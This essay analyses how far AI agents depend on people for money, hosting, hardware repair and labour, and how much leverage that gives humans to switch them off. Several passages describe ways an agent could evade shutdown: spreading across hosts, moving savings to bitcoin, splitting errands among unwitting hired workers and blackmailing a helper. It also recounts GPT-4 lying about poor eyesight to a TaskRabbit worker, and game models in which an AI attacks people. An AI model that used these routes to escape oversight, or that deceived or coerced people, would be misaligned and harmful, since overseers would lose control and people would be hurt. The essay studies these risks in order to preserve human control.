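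People use exchanges to convert tokens into money in a bank account, and most large exchanges ask customers for identification. An agent can avoid exchanges as long as its suppliers accept stablecoins. Those suppliers still have to pay for electricity and staff in ordinary money, so exchanges have leverage over the hosting company instead of the agent.

The hosting company can switch off the machine however much money the agent has in its wallet. Courts can order any of these companies to act if they can identify the company and have authority over it. They cannot usefully fine an agent that has no legal identity. Visa warns that it is unclear who is responsible when an agent's payment goes wrong: the person who gave it the task, the platform, the model's developer or the seller.

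The agent has exchanged one supplier for a market of suppliers. Imagine that 20 hosting companies could serve it, and that each has a 90% chance of recognising it and refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12.$$

The agent therefore has an 88% chance of finding somewhere to run, even though each of the 20 hosts has a 90% chance of acting against it. A single issuer that was equally likely to act would have a 90% chance of freezing the agent's money. A shared warning list or a court order to all 20 hosts would improve the odds of stopping the agent, because the hosts would no longer be deciding separately.

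Circle's control over USDC gives people leverage over agents only while those agents need USDC. An agent that expected Circle to freeze its USDC could convert its savings to bitcoin, which has no issuer to freeze it. The agent would then need a host that accepted bitcoin, and its savings could lose a fifth of their value in a month.

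## Robots and the work of maintenance

An AI agent with money can rent a server, but when a memory module in that server fails, someone has to open the machine and replace it. The hosting company employs people to make repairs, and so do the power station and the chip factory that supply it. AI could stop depending on these people if its machines lasted long enough without repairs, or if robots learned to do the work.

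### Repairs in the server room

Software already does much of the maintenance that doesn't require physical work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how one developer maintains thousands of GPUs. Health checks run constantly on every machine. If a machine fails one, software stops sending it new work and starts a repair. Depending on the fault, that means rebooting the machine, switching its power off and on, or handing it to the vendor. A repaired machine must pass a stress test of at least two hours before it returns to work.

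Google has also automated most of the diagnosis. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that uses a faulty machine's test results to identify which of its more than 100 replaceable parts caused the fault, then gives a technician repair instructions. For a faulty processor, the technician first takes it out and plugs it back in. If that fails, they replace the processor and then, if needed, the motherboard.

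In a live trial on machines with NVIDIA's H100 chips, automatic diagnosis covered 94% of cases, up from 83% under Google's older rules. Average downtime fell by 18%, although that estimate is based on only 225 repairs and could be quite inaccurate. Technicians still did all the unplugging and swapping.

Waiting for those technicians can be the slowest part of a repair. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 AI chips whose operators automated their checks and cut the average time to return a machine to use from 56 hours to 5. After that, the main limit on repairs was the schedule of the outside company that serviced the chips.

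### A data centre on the seabed

Microsoft has tested how servers fare when nobody can repair them. In spring 2018, its Project Natick team lowered a sealed steel tube full of servers to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands and left it there for 25 months. DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* reports that six of the 855 underwater servers failed (0.7%), compared with eight of the 135 comparison servers in an ordinary data centre on land (5.9%).

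The servers that nobody could repair were about eight times as reliable as those with staff nearby, though so few failed that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 24. Microsoft suspects this was mainly because the tube contained dry nitrogen, which corrodes parts less than oxygen does, and because nobody was inside to bump into things. If the second explanation is right, technicians cause some of the failures in staffed data centers.

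Microsoft planned to run sites like this without repairs. Operators would switch off the few servers that failed early and replace the whole set about every five years. Replacement still required a lot of human work, since raising the tube took a barge, winches, calm seas and a full day.

Natick's servers were also ordinary cloud machines, which run much cooler than racks of AI chips. Microsoft has since ended the project, although Noelle Walsh, the head of its data-centre operations, told DCD that it had worked. When asked about data centres staffed by robots, Walsh said the company was interested in robots mainly because new servers are so heavy, and that "we need people".

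### Ten thousand chips and no repairs

Suppose nobody enters a site with 10,000 AI chips for three years, while its power, cooling and network connections keep working. If a fraction $f$ of the chips is lost for good in each period, the number left after $n$ periods is

$$N = 10{,}000 \times (1-f)^n.$$

The hard part is choosing $f$. Failures are certainly frequent. Hoffman and Smith (2026), in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, point out that with more than 10,000 GPUs, even a failure rate of 0.01% guarantees one every day. But operators count different things as failures, and their rates vary widely:

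- On an average day, 0.08% of the machines in Google's TPUv4 supercomputers fail, according to Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues (2024), in *Resiliency at Scale*. TPUs are Google's own AI chips. With four to a machine, the site would lose two machines on its first day.
- Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. From 54 days of that run, Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* extrapolates that about 9% of the GPUs would fail each year.
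- IBM has reported hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, many of which needed the vendor to make a repair, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026).
- In Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, more than 95% of the best-cooled GPUs survived three years. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, uses this to argue that chips last longer than people think.

This table shows how many chips would remain if each failure were permanent.

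| Where the failure rate comes from | Chips left after three years |
|---|---|
| Natick, under water | About 9,900 |
| Titan, best-cooled GPUs | Over 9,500 |
| Natick's comparison servers on land | About 9,200 |
| Meta's Llama 3 training run | About 7,500 |
| Google's TPUv4 machines | About 4,200 |
| IBM | About 1,600–4,800 |

The lower numbers are too pessimistic, because many of the machines they count as lost returned to service without a repair. *Leto* (2026) cites two studies of how often this happens. Restarting the training job on the same hardware resolved 23% of failures at ByteDance and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. If the same shares applied to Google's machines, between about 5,100 and 7,900 chips would remain. This correction is rough because the shares come from other companies' clusters, and it still counts machines as lost when a power cycle would have restored them.

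My best reading of these numbers would put the result somewhere above half, and quite possibly above three quarters.

 The site would therefore lose capacity slowly, and most of it would still be there after three years.

Age and heat make this less certain. Newer chips draw more power than Titan's did, and *Leto* cites a finding that H100s have 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip as the older A100s.

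The surviving chips might also be hard to use. At a loss of 9% a year, the chance that all eight chips in a server last three years is $0.91^{24}$, or about 10%. The 7,500 working chips would be spread across 1,250 servers, of which about 130 would be intact. Wen and colleagues note that a machine normally stops working when one component fails. If the site's software could not work around a failed chip, only about 1,000 chips would remain in use.

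Some faults leave a chip running but make its results wrong. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs in which numerical errors caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven machines, but finding the cause took from several hours to several days. An AI could perhaps diagnose these faults itself, and the remedy is simply to stop using the faulty machine.

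The biggest simplification is assuming that the cooling keeps working. Suppose each cooling loop has two pumps but needs only one, and each pump has a 10% chance of failing in a given year. If technicians replace a broken pump within days, the loop almost never stops. If nobody replaces it, the chance that both pumps fail within three years is $(1-0.9^3)^2$, or about 7%. A site with 20 such loops would lose one or two on average in that time, along with all the chips they cool.

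Refusing to repair an AI system is therefore a very slow way to stop it. Three years is also long enough for the AI to look for other people or machines to do the repairs.

### Mines, power stations and chip factories

Outside the data centre, machines have taken over a lot of routine work and left people to handle the exceptions. Rio Tinto has run driverless trucks at its iron ore mines in Western Australia since 2008. Staff supervise them from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away, but mechanics at the mines still repair them. Many power stations can run for hours without anyone touching the controls, but without crews most of North America would lose power within a day.

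In modern chip factories, vehicles on overhead rails carry silicon wafers between machines in sealed boxes. The remaining workers mostly maintain the machines and work out why a batch has gone wrong. A robot that could only carry boxes would add little. To replace these workers, a robot would need to recognise an unfamiliar fault, reach the right part and fix it without damaging a machine that may cost over $100 million.

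### Robots with jobs

Robots have so far made little difference to this kind of work. The best-known ones in data centres are patrol robots. Novva, a data-centre company in Utah, has used Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to walk its halls and check temperatures. Spot can report an overheating server, but a technician has to fix it.

Humanoid robots could in principle use the same tools and doorways as people. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 of them in 2025 and that production had been doubling every six months. But most of these robots could do little useful work, and buyers mainly wanted them for research or marketing. Manufacturers also made about 570,000 robotic arms that year, mostly for factories that already had uses for them.

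Prices for humanoid robots have fallen quickly. In 2025 the Chinese company Unitree announced a small humanoid for $5,900, and 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household model. We can't infer from a low price how much work a robot can do before it breaks.

Records from real workplaces are a better guide, although most come from the manufacturers. In November 2025, Figure reported that its humanoids had spent about 11 months at a BMW factory in South Carolina, where they loaded more than 90,000 metal parts for welding. They ran for about 1,250 hours in total, less than one full-time employee would work in that period. The forearm, which contains much of the machinery for the wrist and hand, failed most often. The same month, Agility Robotics said its Digit robots had moved over 100,000 plastic crates at a warehouse in Georgia. Both jobs involve repeating one movement with familiar objects,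 which is much easier than repairing a server.

Robots have made more progress at keeping themselves charged. In July 2025 the Chinese company UBTech showed a humanoid replacing its own battery in about three minutes. This was a demonstration, but swapping a battery at a purpose-built station is simple and predictable, and it would be much harder for a robot to replace a worn motor in its own elbow.

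### Why breakdowns matter so much

A robot workforce that maintains itself has to spend some of its working hours on repairs. Suppose a robot works for 40 hours between breakdowns, and each repair takes 10 hours of another robot's time. Repairs then take a quarter of the robots' working hours. With 400 hours between breakdowns, they take only 2.5%. If each repair took more than 40 hours in the first case, the robots would break down faster than they could fix one another, however many there were.

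If the robots cannot be repaired at all, the number in service depends on how fast factories replace them:

$$\text{robots in service} = \text{robots made per year} \times \text{years each one lasts}.$$

Ten million new robots a year would sustain a workforce of 50 million if each lasted five years, but only about 190,000 if each lasted a week.

Building ten million humanoids a year would itself be ambitious. Denain and Rivière think that if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million. The main bottleneck is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Existing reducer factories could supply about 500,000 humanoids a year if they served no other customers. New robot factories would take at least six to nine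 months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere.

These estimates assume that people run the factories and that robots do not yet help build more robots. Denain and Rivière expect such help to speed up production eventually, but only after manufacturers have deployed many capable robots.

### Cotra's ten years and Lee's fifty

The 2026 debate between Cotra and Lee is mainly about how long it will take robots to do all of this work. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Cotra had called a self-sufficient AI population plausible within five to ten years. In the debate, she says one is more likely than not within ten years and could come much sooner. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, puts the chance within twenty years at less than 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, with a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

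Cotra and Lee start from different views of what holds robots back. Cotra suspects the main problem is software. Factories already make thousands of humanoid bodies, so if AI learned to control them well, they could become useful quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object with just enough force. Dancing is easier for robots because they don't have to handle anything.

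Cotra accepts that robotic hands might be a real obstacle, but she asks whether the problem is cost or a lack of knowledge. If someone could build an excellent hand for $100 million, engineers already know how to make one, and production could bring the cost down. If nobody could build one at any price, progress would depend on new research. Lee himself suggests that even with poor hands, cheap, reliable robots could do most tasks if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs.

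Lee puts more weight on durability and the cost of repairs. A person can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week has to go back to the factory, which makes it useless to most businesses even if it works perfectly until then. His example is Starship's delivery robots, which worked well when he first saw them six years earlier and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still far from common, possibly because they need human labour to maintain them and each delivery earns little profit.

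Cotra asks whether Lee would trust a trend once production of good robots was doubling every year. Lee agrees that costs fall predictably as production grows, but says nobody can predict how long it will take to make a robot reliable. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of situations about ten years ago, and it was very hard to predict when it would handle nearly all the rest. Lee says the technology now basically works, but he expects Waymo to spend years more building factories and getting regulators' approval before most taxis are driverless.

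### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Even a robot with perfect hands would need to know how to do the work. Lee points to the thousands of specialists in Taiwan's chip factories who have learned from experience which settings a particular machine needs. He thinks much of this tacit knowledge is not in any textbook.

TSMC's first factory in Arizona suggests how much chipmaking depends on workers' knowledge. In 2023 the company delayed the factory because it could not find enough workers with the right skills, and it sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to help. The factory was producing chips in volume by the end of 2024. TSMC was able to transfer the knowledge to another continent within a few years, but it relied on people who already had it. An AI that had to run a factory after those people were gone could not ask them for help.

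Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work while people are still doing it. This argument depends on chip makers being unable to meet the demand for AI chips. Lee doubts that chip makers would gain so much from automating these tasks. He assumes that factories have already automated most of their routine work, and that the remaining work is done by people who understand the machines.

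This part of the disagreement may depend on how the training happens. Every time Google's diagnostic system recommends a repair, a technician carries it out and a test shows whether it worked. Wen and colleagues train the system on records of these repairs, including the unsuccessful ones. They also found that after training on one kind of machine, the system needed only a tenth as much data to learn a new one. If chip makers kept similar records, a model would learn some of what their specialists know without anyone having to write it down. But a repair record only captures what someone measured, so it would leave out, for example, a technician noticing that a pump sounds wrong.

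### The last 1% of each job

Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job and hire a person for the rest, because this is cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. A simple robot bolted to the floor might do most of the work at one factory station, while a person brings it boxes of parts. The company then expands by adding more robots and more people.

The last 1% of the work also takes more than 1% of the workers. Suppose robots do 99% of the work at a mine that used to employ 100 people. The remaining work would fill one full-time job. But if a breakdown can happen at any hour, someone has to be there day and night, which takes about five people working in shifts. Automating 99% of the work would then cut the workforce by only about 95%, and the same would be true at every other remote site.

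Cotra thinks more general robots will eventually take over these remaining tasks. She compares this to software, where programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but language models learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time. A robot trained on a very wide range of physical tasks might similarly handle a job it wasn't trained for.

They both name observations that would change their minds:

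| What to watch | What would move Cotra towards a later date | What would move Lee towards an earlier date |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hands | Little improvement over the next few years | Cheap, reliable robots in large numbers, even with poor hands |
| General-purpose robot software | No clear progress beyond recent demonstrations | Humanoids that can step into more and more existing jobs |
| Number and cost of humanoids | Production stops growing | Rapid growth, with lower prices and easier repairs |
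| Chip factories and power supply | People keep doing the same tasks as now | Less important to him unless humanoids do the work |

Most of the humanoid robots being produced are not doing paid work, so the rapid growth in their production is weaker evidence for Cotra's view than it seems. Lee's test would be more convincing if it counted only repeat purchases by businesses that had seen how often their first robots needed repairs.

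Few other forecasts exist to compare with theirs. *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that AI would need to sustain itself and concludes that full self-sufficiency could take more than a century at current levels of technology. That number is weak evidence because it comes from asking chatbots to rate how difficult each technology would be. The list is more useful. It includes diagnosing faults, which Google had largely automated for its own machines by 2026, and supplying spare parts, which still depended on a worldwide industry.

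### People who take instructions from AI

An AI does not have to wait for robots if it can get people to do the physical work. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* treats this as the first stage of a rapid industrial expansion, with AI directing human workers before robot factories take over. Lee thinks an AI could theoretically run a whole society this way, through cameras and earpieces, though he hopes people would refuse. He thinks it could do so a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost.

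Google's technicians already work in a limited version of this arrangement, since they often get instructions from an AI about which part to replace. They are trained employees who can object to a bad instruction, and Google's engineers set the rules. But the system changes what a technician needs to know, and if the instructions are good enough, someone with a screwdriver and no training might follow them successfully.

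AI agents can also find human help outside any company. In a 2023 safety test of OpenAI's GPT-4, the model asked a worker on the freelance site TaskRabbit to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep bots out of a website. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. Researchers had set up the task and helped the model carry it out. In February 2026, a website called RentAHuman began offering people's services directly to AI agents, which can search for someone nearby and book them to collect a parcel or take a photograph. The site shows that such a service is possible, but early reports described many more people looking for work than jobs, so it is not evidence that agents rely on the service.

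An agent with money could hire people to swap faulty parts for a small fraction of what its chips cost. At Google's failure rate, a site with 10,000 chips would have about two faulty machines a day. If half of them needed someone to swap a part, and each visit cost $100, the visits would cost about $36,500 a year. Renting 10,000 chips at $2.50 an hour would cost about $219 million a year. Even if the agent paid ten times as much per visit, the total would be less than 0.2 percent of the rental cost.

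This weakens individual workers' leverage long before it weakens the leverage of people in general. The agent still needs the work done, but if one person refuses, it can ask another.

The agent can also divide the work so that nobody sees its purpose. One person might sign for a box of memory modules, a second deliver it to a rented warehouse, and a third plug the modules in. Like Butler's bee, these people don't know what they are helping. Each has run an ordinary errand for machines that belong to a system its operator has tried to shut down. An agent that could not find willing helpers might instead threaten someone, for example with stolen private messages, which would give that person a reason to keep quiet.

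Hired workers are less useful to an AI agent where access is restricted. A stranger cannot walk into a guarded data centre and open a server, and few people can get replacement parts for the newest AI racks without going through the manufacturer. An agent could more easily have workers maintain gaming computers in a rented garage, with parts from an ordinary shop. The identity checks that Barnett and colleagues propose for freelance sites would also hinder the agent, unless a person knowingly hired workers on its behalf.

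## Mutual dependence: trade, human labour and the cost of switching off

An AI agent that pays people to repair its machines depends on them, and people who live on that pay depend on the agent. Both sides may therefore do better by trading than by fighting, but people who need an AI system will also hesitate to switch it off.

### Contracts instead of conflict

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, make the best-developed case for trade. They consider the case of AI systems that are about as capable as people but have different goals. Under current law such a system is property, so its owner may delete or retrain it, and will want to as soon as a version with more suitable goals is ready. This gives the AI a reason to strike first, which in turn gives people a reason to strike before it does.

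Salib and Goldstein treat this as a game between two players. The numbers are only illustrative, and higher is better.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. If they don't, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked.

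A treaty would not solve this, because if one side broke it and won, nobody would be left to take that side to court. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be switched off would help, since people would have to give something up to grant it and could withdraw it later. They propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which companies already have. An AI could then sell a vaccine design in return for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. In their example, each deal is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals both have more than the 5,000 they could have gained by a successful attack.

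This sum assumes that a deal in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would in general just mean more deals were needed, but that is true only if the discount is very small. Suppose there is a chance $d$ after each deal that trade ends for good, perhaps because a new government cancels the AI's rights. If the AI gains $v$ from each deal, trade is worth

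$$\frac{v}{d}$$

to it on average. With $v = 3$, this exceeds 5,000 only if $d$ is below 0.06%. At 0.1%, trade is worth 3,000, and the AI would do better to attack people who were not expecting it.

### When human work loses value

If $d$ is 0.04%, trade lasts for 2,500 deals on average, and at $v = 3$ it is worth 7,500. If human work becomes less useful to the AI and $v$ falls to 2, trade is worth 5,000, the same as a successful surprise attack. Below $v = 2$, a successful attack is worth more than trade.

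Peace becomes fragile before it reaches that point. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that contracts do not remove the risk of war, because an AI that expects people to attack will still do better to attack them. If $q$ is the chance that people will trade peacefully, and the AI gets nothing when they attack it unprepared, trading is the better choice when

$$q\,\frac{v}{d} > 5{,}000\,q + 1{,}000\,(1-q).$$

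| AI's gain per deal | Value of continued trade | How sure the AI must be that people won't attack |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7,500 | More than 29% |
| 2.4 | 6,000 | More than 50% |
| 2 | 5,000 | Even certainty only makes the options equal |
| 1 | 2,500 | Attacking is always better |

A modest fall in the value of human work can therefore stop an AI from giving people the benefit of the doubt. Salib and Goldstein want governments to grant the rights while AI systems are still weak, partly so that later systems have a reason to expect peaceful trade.

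The game also treats the choice as permanent, but an AI could trade while it needs people and attack once robots have replaced them. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights might only delay a conflict, and that the AI could use its earnings to become stronger in the meantime. They would therefore give the AI duties as well as rights, such as not buying weapons or improving its own abilities without human oversight. Fines and lost contracts would give it a reason to comply, but only while it valued trade and people could enforce the rules.

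War destroys resources, which gives both sides a reason for peace even if neither needs the other's work. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning what is left. Each expects 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives them more than that. But if the AI's chance of winning rises to 95%, it expects 76% from a war and people expect 4%. Both sides would then do better with a peaceful split that left people only 5%, which few people would call a good outcome.

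There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite a study of Indian cities that found less religious violence today where Hindus and Muslims had historically traded with each other. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace talks. Both studies concern people who could not copy themselves or expect to do without the other side within a few years, so they are weak evidence of how an AI would act.

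### Comparative advantage and a living wage

Economists usually argue that people could still have something to sell to an AI that was better than them at every job, because of comparative advantage. The AI can benefit from hiring people who are worse at a job if doing it itself would take it away from more valuable work.

Suppose an AI could repair a server by using 10 GPU-hours of computing (one GPU for ten hours) to control a robot, while a person would need five hours for the same repair. If the AI values a GPU-hour at $2.50, using the robot costs it $25, not counting the robot itself. The AI would therefore gain by hiring a person for less than $5 an hour. A person who could earn only $3 an hour elsewhere would also gain if the wage were between $3 and $5.

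Comparative advantage guarantees that such gains are possible, but they may be too small to live on. A person who needs $10 an hour for food and rent cannot get by on $5. If better software let the robot do the repair with one GPU-hour, the most the AI would pay would fall to 50 cents an hour.

Salib and Goldstein emphasise an opposing effect. A more capable AI can do more with each hour of computing, so it loses more by spending that hour on repairs. If a GPU-hour became worth $250 to the AI and the robot still needed ten for the job, the AI would pay up to $500 an hour for human help. Wages would then depend on whether the value of computing rose faster than the amount needed for each job fell, which economic theory does not settle.

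The case for trade also depends on what the AI is short of. People do not need AI chips to live, so an AI that lacks chips can hire people without giving up what it values most. Energy is different because people need it too. The average person's share of world energy use, including food, heating and transport, is about 2.4 kilowatts, enough to run roughly two H100 chips and their share of the server's other hardware. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope a very capable AI would find new sources of energy first, such as fusion.

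Comparative advantage also does not show that an AI would prefer trade to force. The principle is about whether to hire someone or do the job yourself. An AI strong enough to take what people own has another option, and whether it uses that option depends on how much it would lose in a conflict.

Horses show what can happen to workers whose labour still has some value. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still pull carts, but for most owners the work was no longer worth the cost of the feed. People have protections that horses lacked, including property, votes and governments that answer to them. These protections would be enough if they continued after human work was no longer needed.

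### Why institutions serve people

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues doubt that mutual dependence between humans and AI would last. Their paper *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states and companies have served people partly because they could not function without them. A government that ruins its citizens' livelihoods loses tax revenue, and soldiers may refuse its orders to fire on a crowd. A company has to offer wages that workers will accept and goods that customers want. This dependence adds to the effect of laws and elections, and gives institutions a reason to respond to people even where the laws are weak.

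AI could remove the need for human labour one step at a time. Suppose an insurance company replaces most of its staff with AI because its competitors have done so. Other industries follow, and the government collects less tax from wages and more from a few AI companies, so officials give more weight to what those companies want. The companies spend part of their profits on lobbying and the media, and the next laws make automation easier. By the time the public objects, a strike would disrupt very little, and the police might use machines that cannot refuse an order.

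Nobody has to plan this outcome, and each AI system may do exactly what its owner asks. Managers who dislike the trend might still join it, because a company that kept its staff would lose business. Countries might do the same for fear of falling behind their rivals.

Tax revenue is a rough measure of how much a state needs its workers. Individual income and payroll taxes make up more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, and much of that comes from wages. Countries funded mainly by oil are a partial preview of a state that does not need to tax wages. Many of them are authoritarian, and political scientists have long argued that oil revenue helps such governments ignore their citizens. But Norway, which already had strong institutions when it found oil in 1969, remained a democracy. This suggests that such institutions can survive when the state's need for its workers, which helped support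 them, is reduced. Norway still taxes wages, though, and most of its adults work, so its example does not show what would happen if that need disappeared.

Another objection is that people could live off what they own. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reports that even some experts who expect AI to do nearly all work think people will remain in the economy as owners and consumers. Pensioners already live this way, and in many countries politicians are careful not to upset them. But most people own little, and owners can rely on their property only while courts and police enforce their rights to it. Pensioners also have working children and neighbours who expect to retire one day and so have a reason to defend pensions.

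People could also use AI to defend themselves. A loyal AI adviser could warn a voter that a proposed law would weaken the courts, and help thousands of others organise against it. This is a serious objection to any version of the argument in which people lose power because they don't notice it happening. It is a weaker objection to versions based on competitive pressure, since a manager may understand where automation leads and still be unable to stop it alone.

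Historical evidence is also mixed on whether being needed leads to good treatment. The Black Death made labour scarce across Europe. In England wages rose and serfdom declined, but in much of eastern Europe landlords later tightened their control and tied peasants to the land. Landlords depended on workers in both places, but workers gained where they had leverage because they could leave or refuse.

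Kulveit and colleagues identify people's economic importance as a source of influence that AI could weaken, but nobody has measured how much of our influence comes from it. If most of it comes from elections and property rights instead, people could keep much of their power after losing their economic importance, though they could lose that power too if those rights depend on people being needed.

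### The price of switching off

Institutions may come to need people less, but people are also growing more dependent on AI, which makes them less willing to cut it off. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that an organisation finds it harder to stop a system when it has no workable alternative. They ask whether people could reverse a decision to hand over work, in practice as well as on paper.

A hospital that has sent all its X-rays to an AI service for ten years, and hired no radiologists in that time, can still cancel the contract whenever it likes. But if it cancels tomorrow, patients with broken bones and suspected tumours will wait for a diagnosis, so the hospital will probably put up with a fault that would have made it cancel in the first year.

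How hard it is to switch off a model depends more on whether users have an alternative than on how much they use it. Companies can therefore routinely retire a model that has a successor, but switching off every capable model at once would leave users with nothing to move to. Even replacing a single model can meet resistance. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. In January 2026 it announced the model's final retirement.

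No country has tried that, but failures of widely used computer services give a rough idea of the cost.

| Event | What stopped | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | About 8.5 million Windows computers, after a faulty security update | $5.4 billion in direct losses to the largest US companies |
| Amazon Web Services, October 2025 | Many websites and apps, for up to about 15 hours | $38–581 million in insured losses |
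| ChatGPT in Italy, April 2023 | One chatbot, for about four weeks | A brief and uneven effect on programmers' work |

The insurer Parametrix made the CrowdStrike estimate, which covers the Fortune 500 companies except Microsoft. Those companies take in about $50 billion a day, so the loss was around a tenth of one day's revenue. Losses varied widely between companies, and Delta Air Lines, which cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, put its own at $500 million. The Amazon figure comes from the risk-analysis firm CyberCube and excludes uninsured losses, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

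Italy's case was closest to a deliberate shutdown. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there after an order from the data-protection authority. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied about 8,000 programmers and found that Italians' output fell by around half for two working days, then recovered. More people in Italy also looked for tools to get round the block. In their later study of over 36,000 programmers, less experienced programmers briefly did more and better work, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

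Losing one chatbot in 2023 therefore did little harm, partly because people had not yet built their work around it and could soon reach it by other means. A shutdown of AI agents that handle payments or hospital records would be far more disruptive. It could also last longer than the outages in the table, during which the people affected knew that engineers were working to restore the service. But authorities could plan a shutdown and warn people in advance, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had no warning.

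The price affects how sure officials must be before they act. If a shutdown costs $C$ and there is a probability $p$ that it prevents harm worth $H$, it pays off on average when

$$pH > C.$$

Suppose officials think a warning has a 5% chance of being genuine. A shutdown costing $5.4 billion, as much as the CrowdStrike failure, would be worthwhile if it could prevent more than $108 billion of harm. If people depended on AI ten times as much and the cost rose to $54 billion, the shutdown would have to prevent more than $1.08 trillion of harm. Officials with the same evidence might then wait for more until it was too late for a shutdown to work.

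### How many people must manage without AI

In their November 2026 model of how people and AI systems evolve together, Lo and Zhao ask whether enough people would still be able to live and work without AI for humans to keep it under control. The model treats AI systems like a biological population, in which the kinds that make more copies of themselves become more common. Some systems spend part of their resources on serving people, and the rest spend everything on copying themselves.

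Helping people is costly, so it spreads only if it brings some advantage in return. If people restore the helpful copies first after a shared failure, helpfulness works like insurance. When people always recognise the helpful copies and the AI cannot repair itself, the share of helpful behaviour that spreads best is

$$\frac{\text{chance of a shared failure}}{\text{cost of helping}},$$

up to a maximum of 1. With a 2% chance of failure in each training cycle and a cost of 10%, it is 20%. If the AI's own ability to recover reaches about a fifth of what people can provide, that share drops to zero, however carefully people choose which copies to restore. An AI can therefore still benefit from human help when it no longer has any evolutionary reason to be helpful.

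People can also control AI systems directly by refusing to let unhelpful ones multiply. Suppose an AI gives up a share $c$ of its growth by helping, and an unhelpful one loses a share $\pi$ because people restrict it. If people always judge correctly, helpful systems grow faster only when $\pi > c$.

Lo and Zhao assume that people's ability to impose this penalty is proportional to the share of them, $f$, who can manage without AI. If the penalty would be $\pi_{\max}$ with everyone independent, control requires

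$$f\,\pi_{\max} > c, \quad \text{that is,} \quad f > \frac{c}{\pi_{\max}}.$$

In their example, helping reduces growth by 20% and the largest possible penalty is 50%, so more than 40% of people ($0.2/0.5 = 0.4$) must be able to manage without AI.

Whether that many people stay independent depends on how often AI fails. In the model, independent people have fewer children in normal times because relying on AI is more productive, but only they have children in a generation when AI fails. The share of independent people that does best in the long run is the chance of such a failure divided by the fraction by which independence reduces the number of children in normal times. If independent people have 30% fewer children, that share reaches 40% when the chance of failure is 12% per human generation.

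If a human generation spans 25 AI training cycles and each cycle has a 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in a generation is about 22%, and the share of people who keep the skills to manage without AI settles at about 74%. If the chance of failure is 0.2% per cycle, that share is only about 16%, too low for people to control AI. More reliable AI therefore makes people less able to control it, because fewer of them have a reason to keep those skills.

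The 40% is not an estimate of how many independent people the world needs. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, and a different choice of values changes the answer. If people could impose a penalty of 100%, for example, 20% would be enough. The model also depends on some very strong assumptions:

- People inherit their independence and pass it on to their children. In reality they can learn a skill at school or lose it after a few years in a new job.
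- People who rely on AI have no children at all in a generation when it fails.
- Anyone who can manage without AI adds equally to control. But one engineer with access to a data centre can stop more machines than a thousand self-sufficient farmers.
- People can tell helpful systems from unhelpful ones. When Lo and Zhao allow for mistakes, harsh penalties can favour systems that only appear helpful. In an example with 10% errors, genuine helpfulness does best only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%.

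The model cannot show how many people could manage without AI today, or how quickly that number is falling. Researchers could begin to measure both with a survey, but they would have to test people's skills as well as ask about them. In the hospital example, the useful number is how many X-rays the staff could read correctly on Monday if the AI service were switched off on Sunday night.

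## What can take its place

People can preserve the control that AI's dependence now gives them by keeping the skills to work without it. For example, a hospital whose staff can still read X-rays themselves can switch off a faulty AI service without interrupting its work. Governments and companies could also build new kinds of dependence into chips, accounts and wallets, or try to make AI systems that stay safe even when nobody can cut them off.

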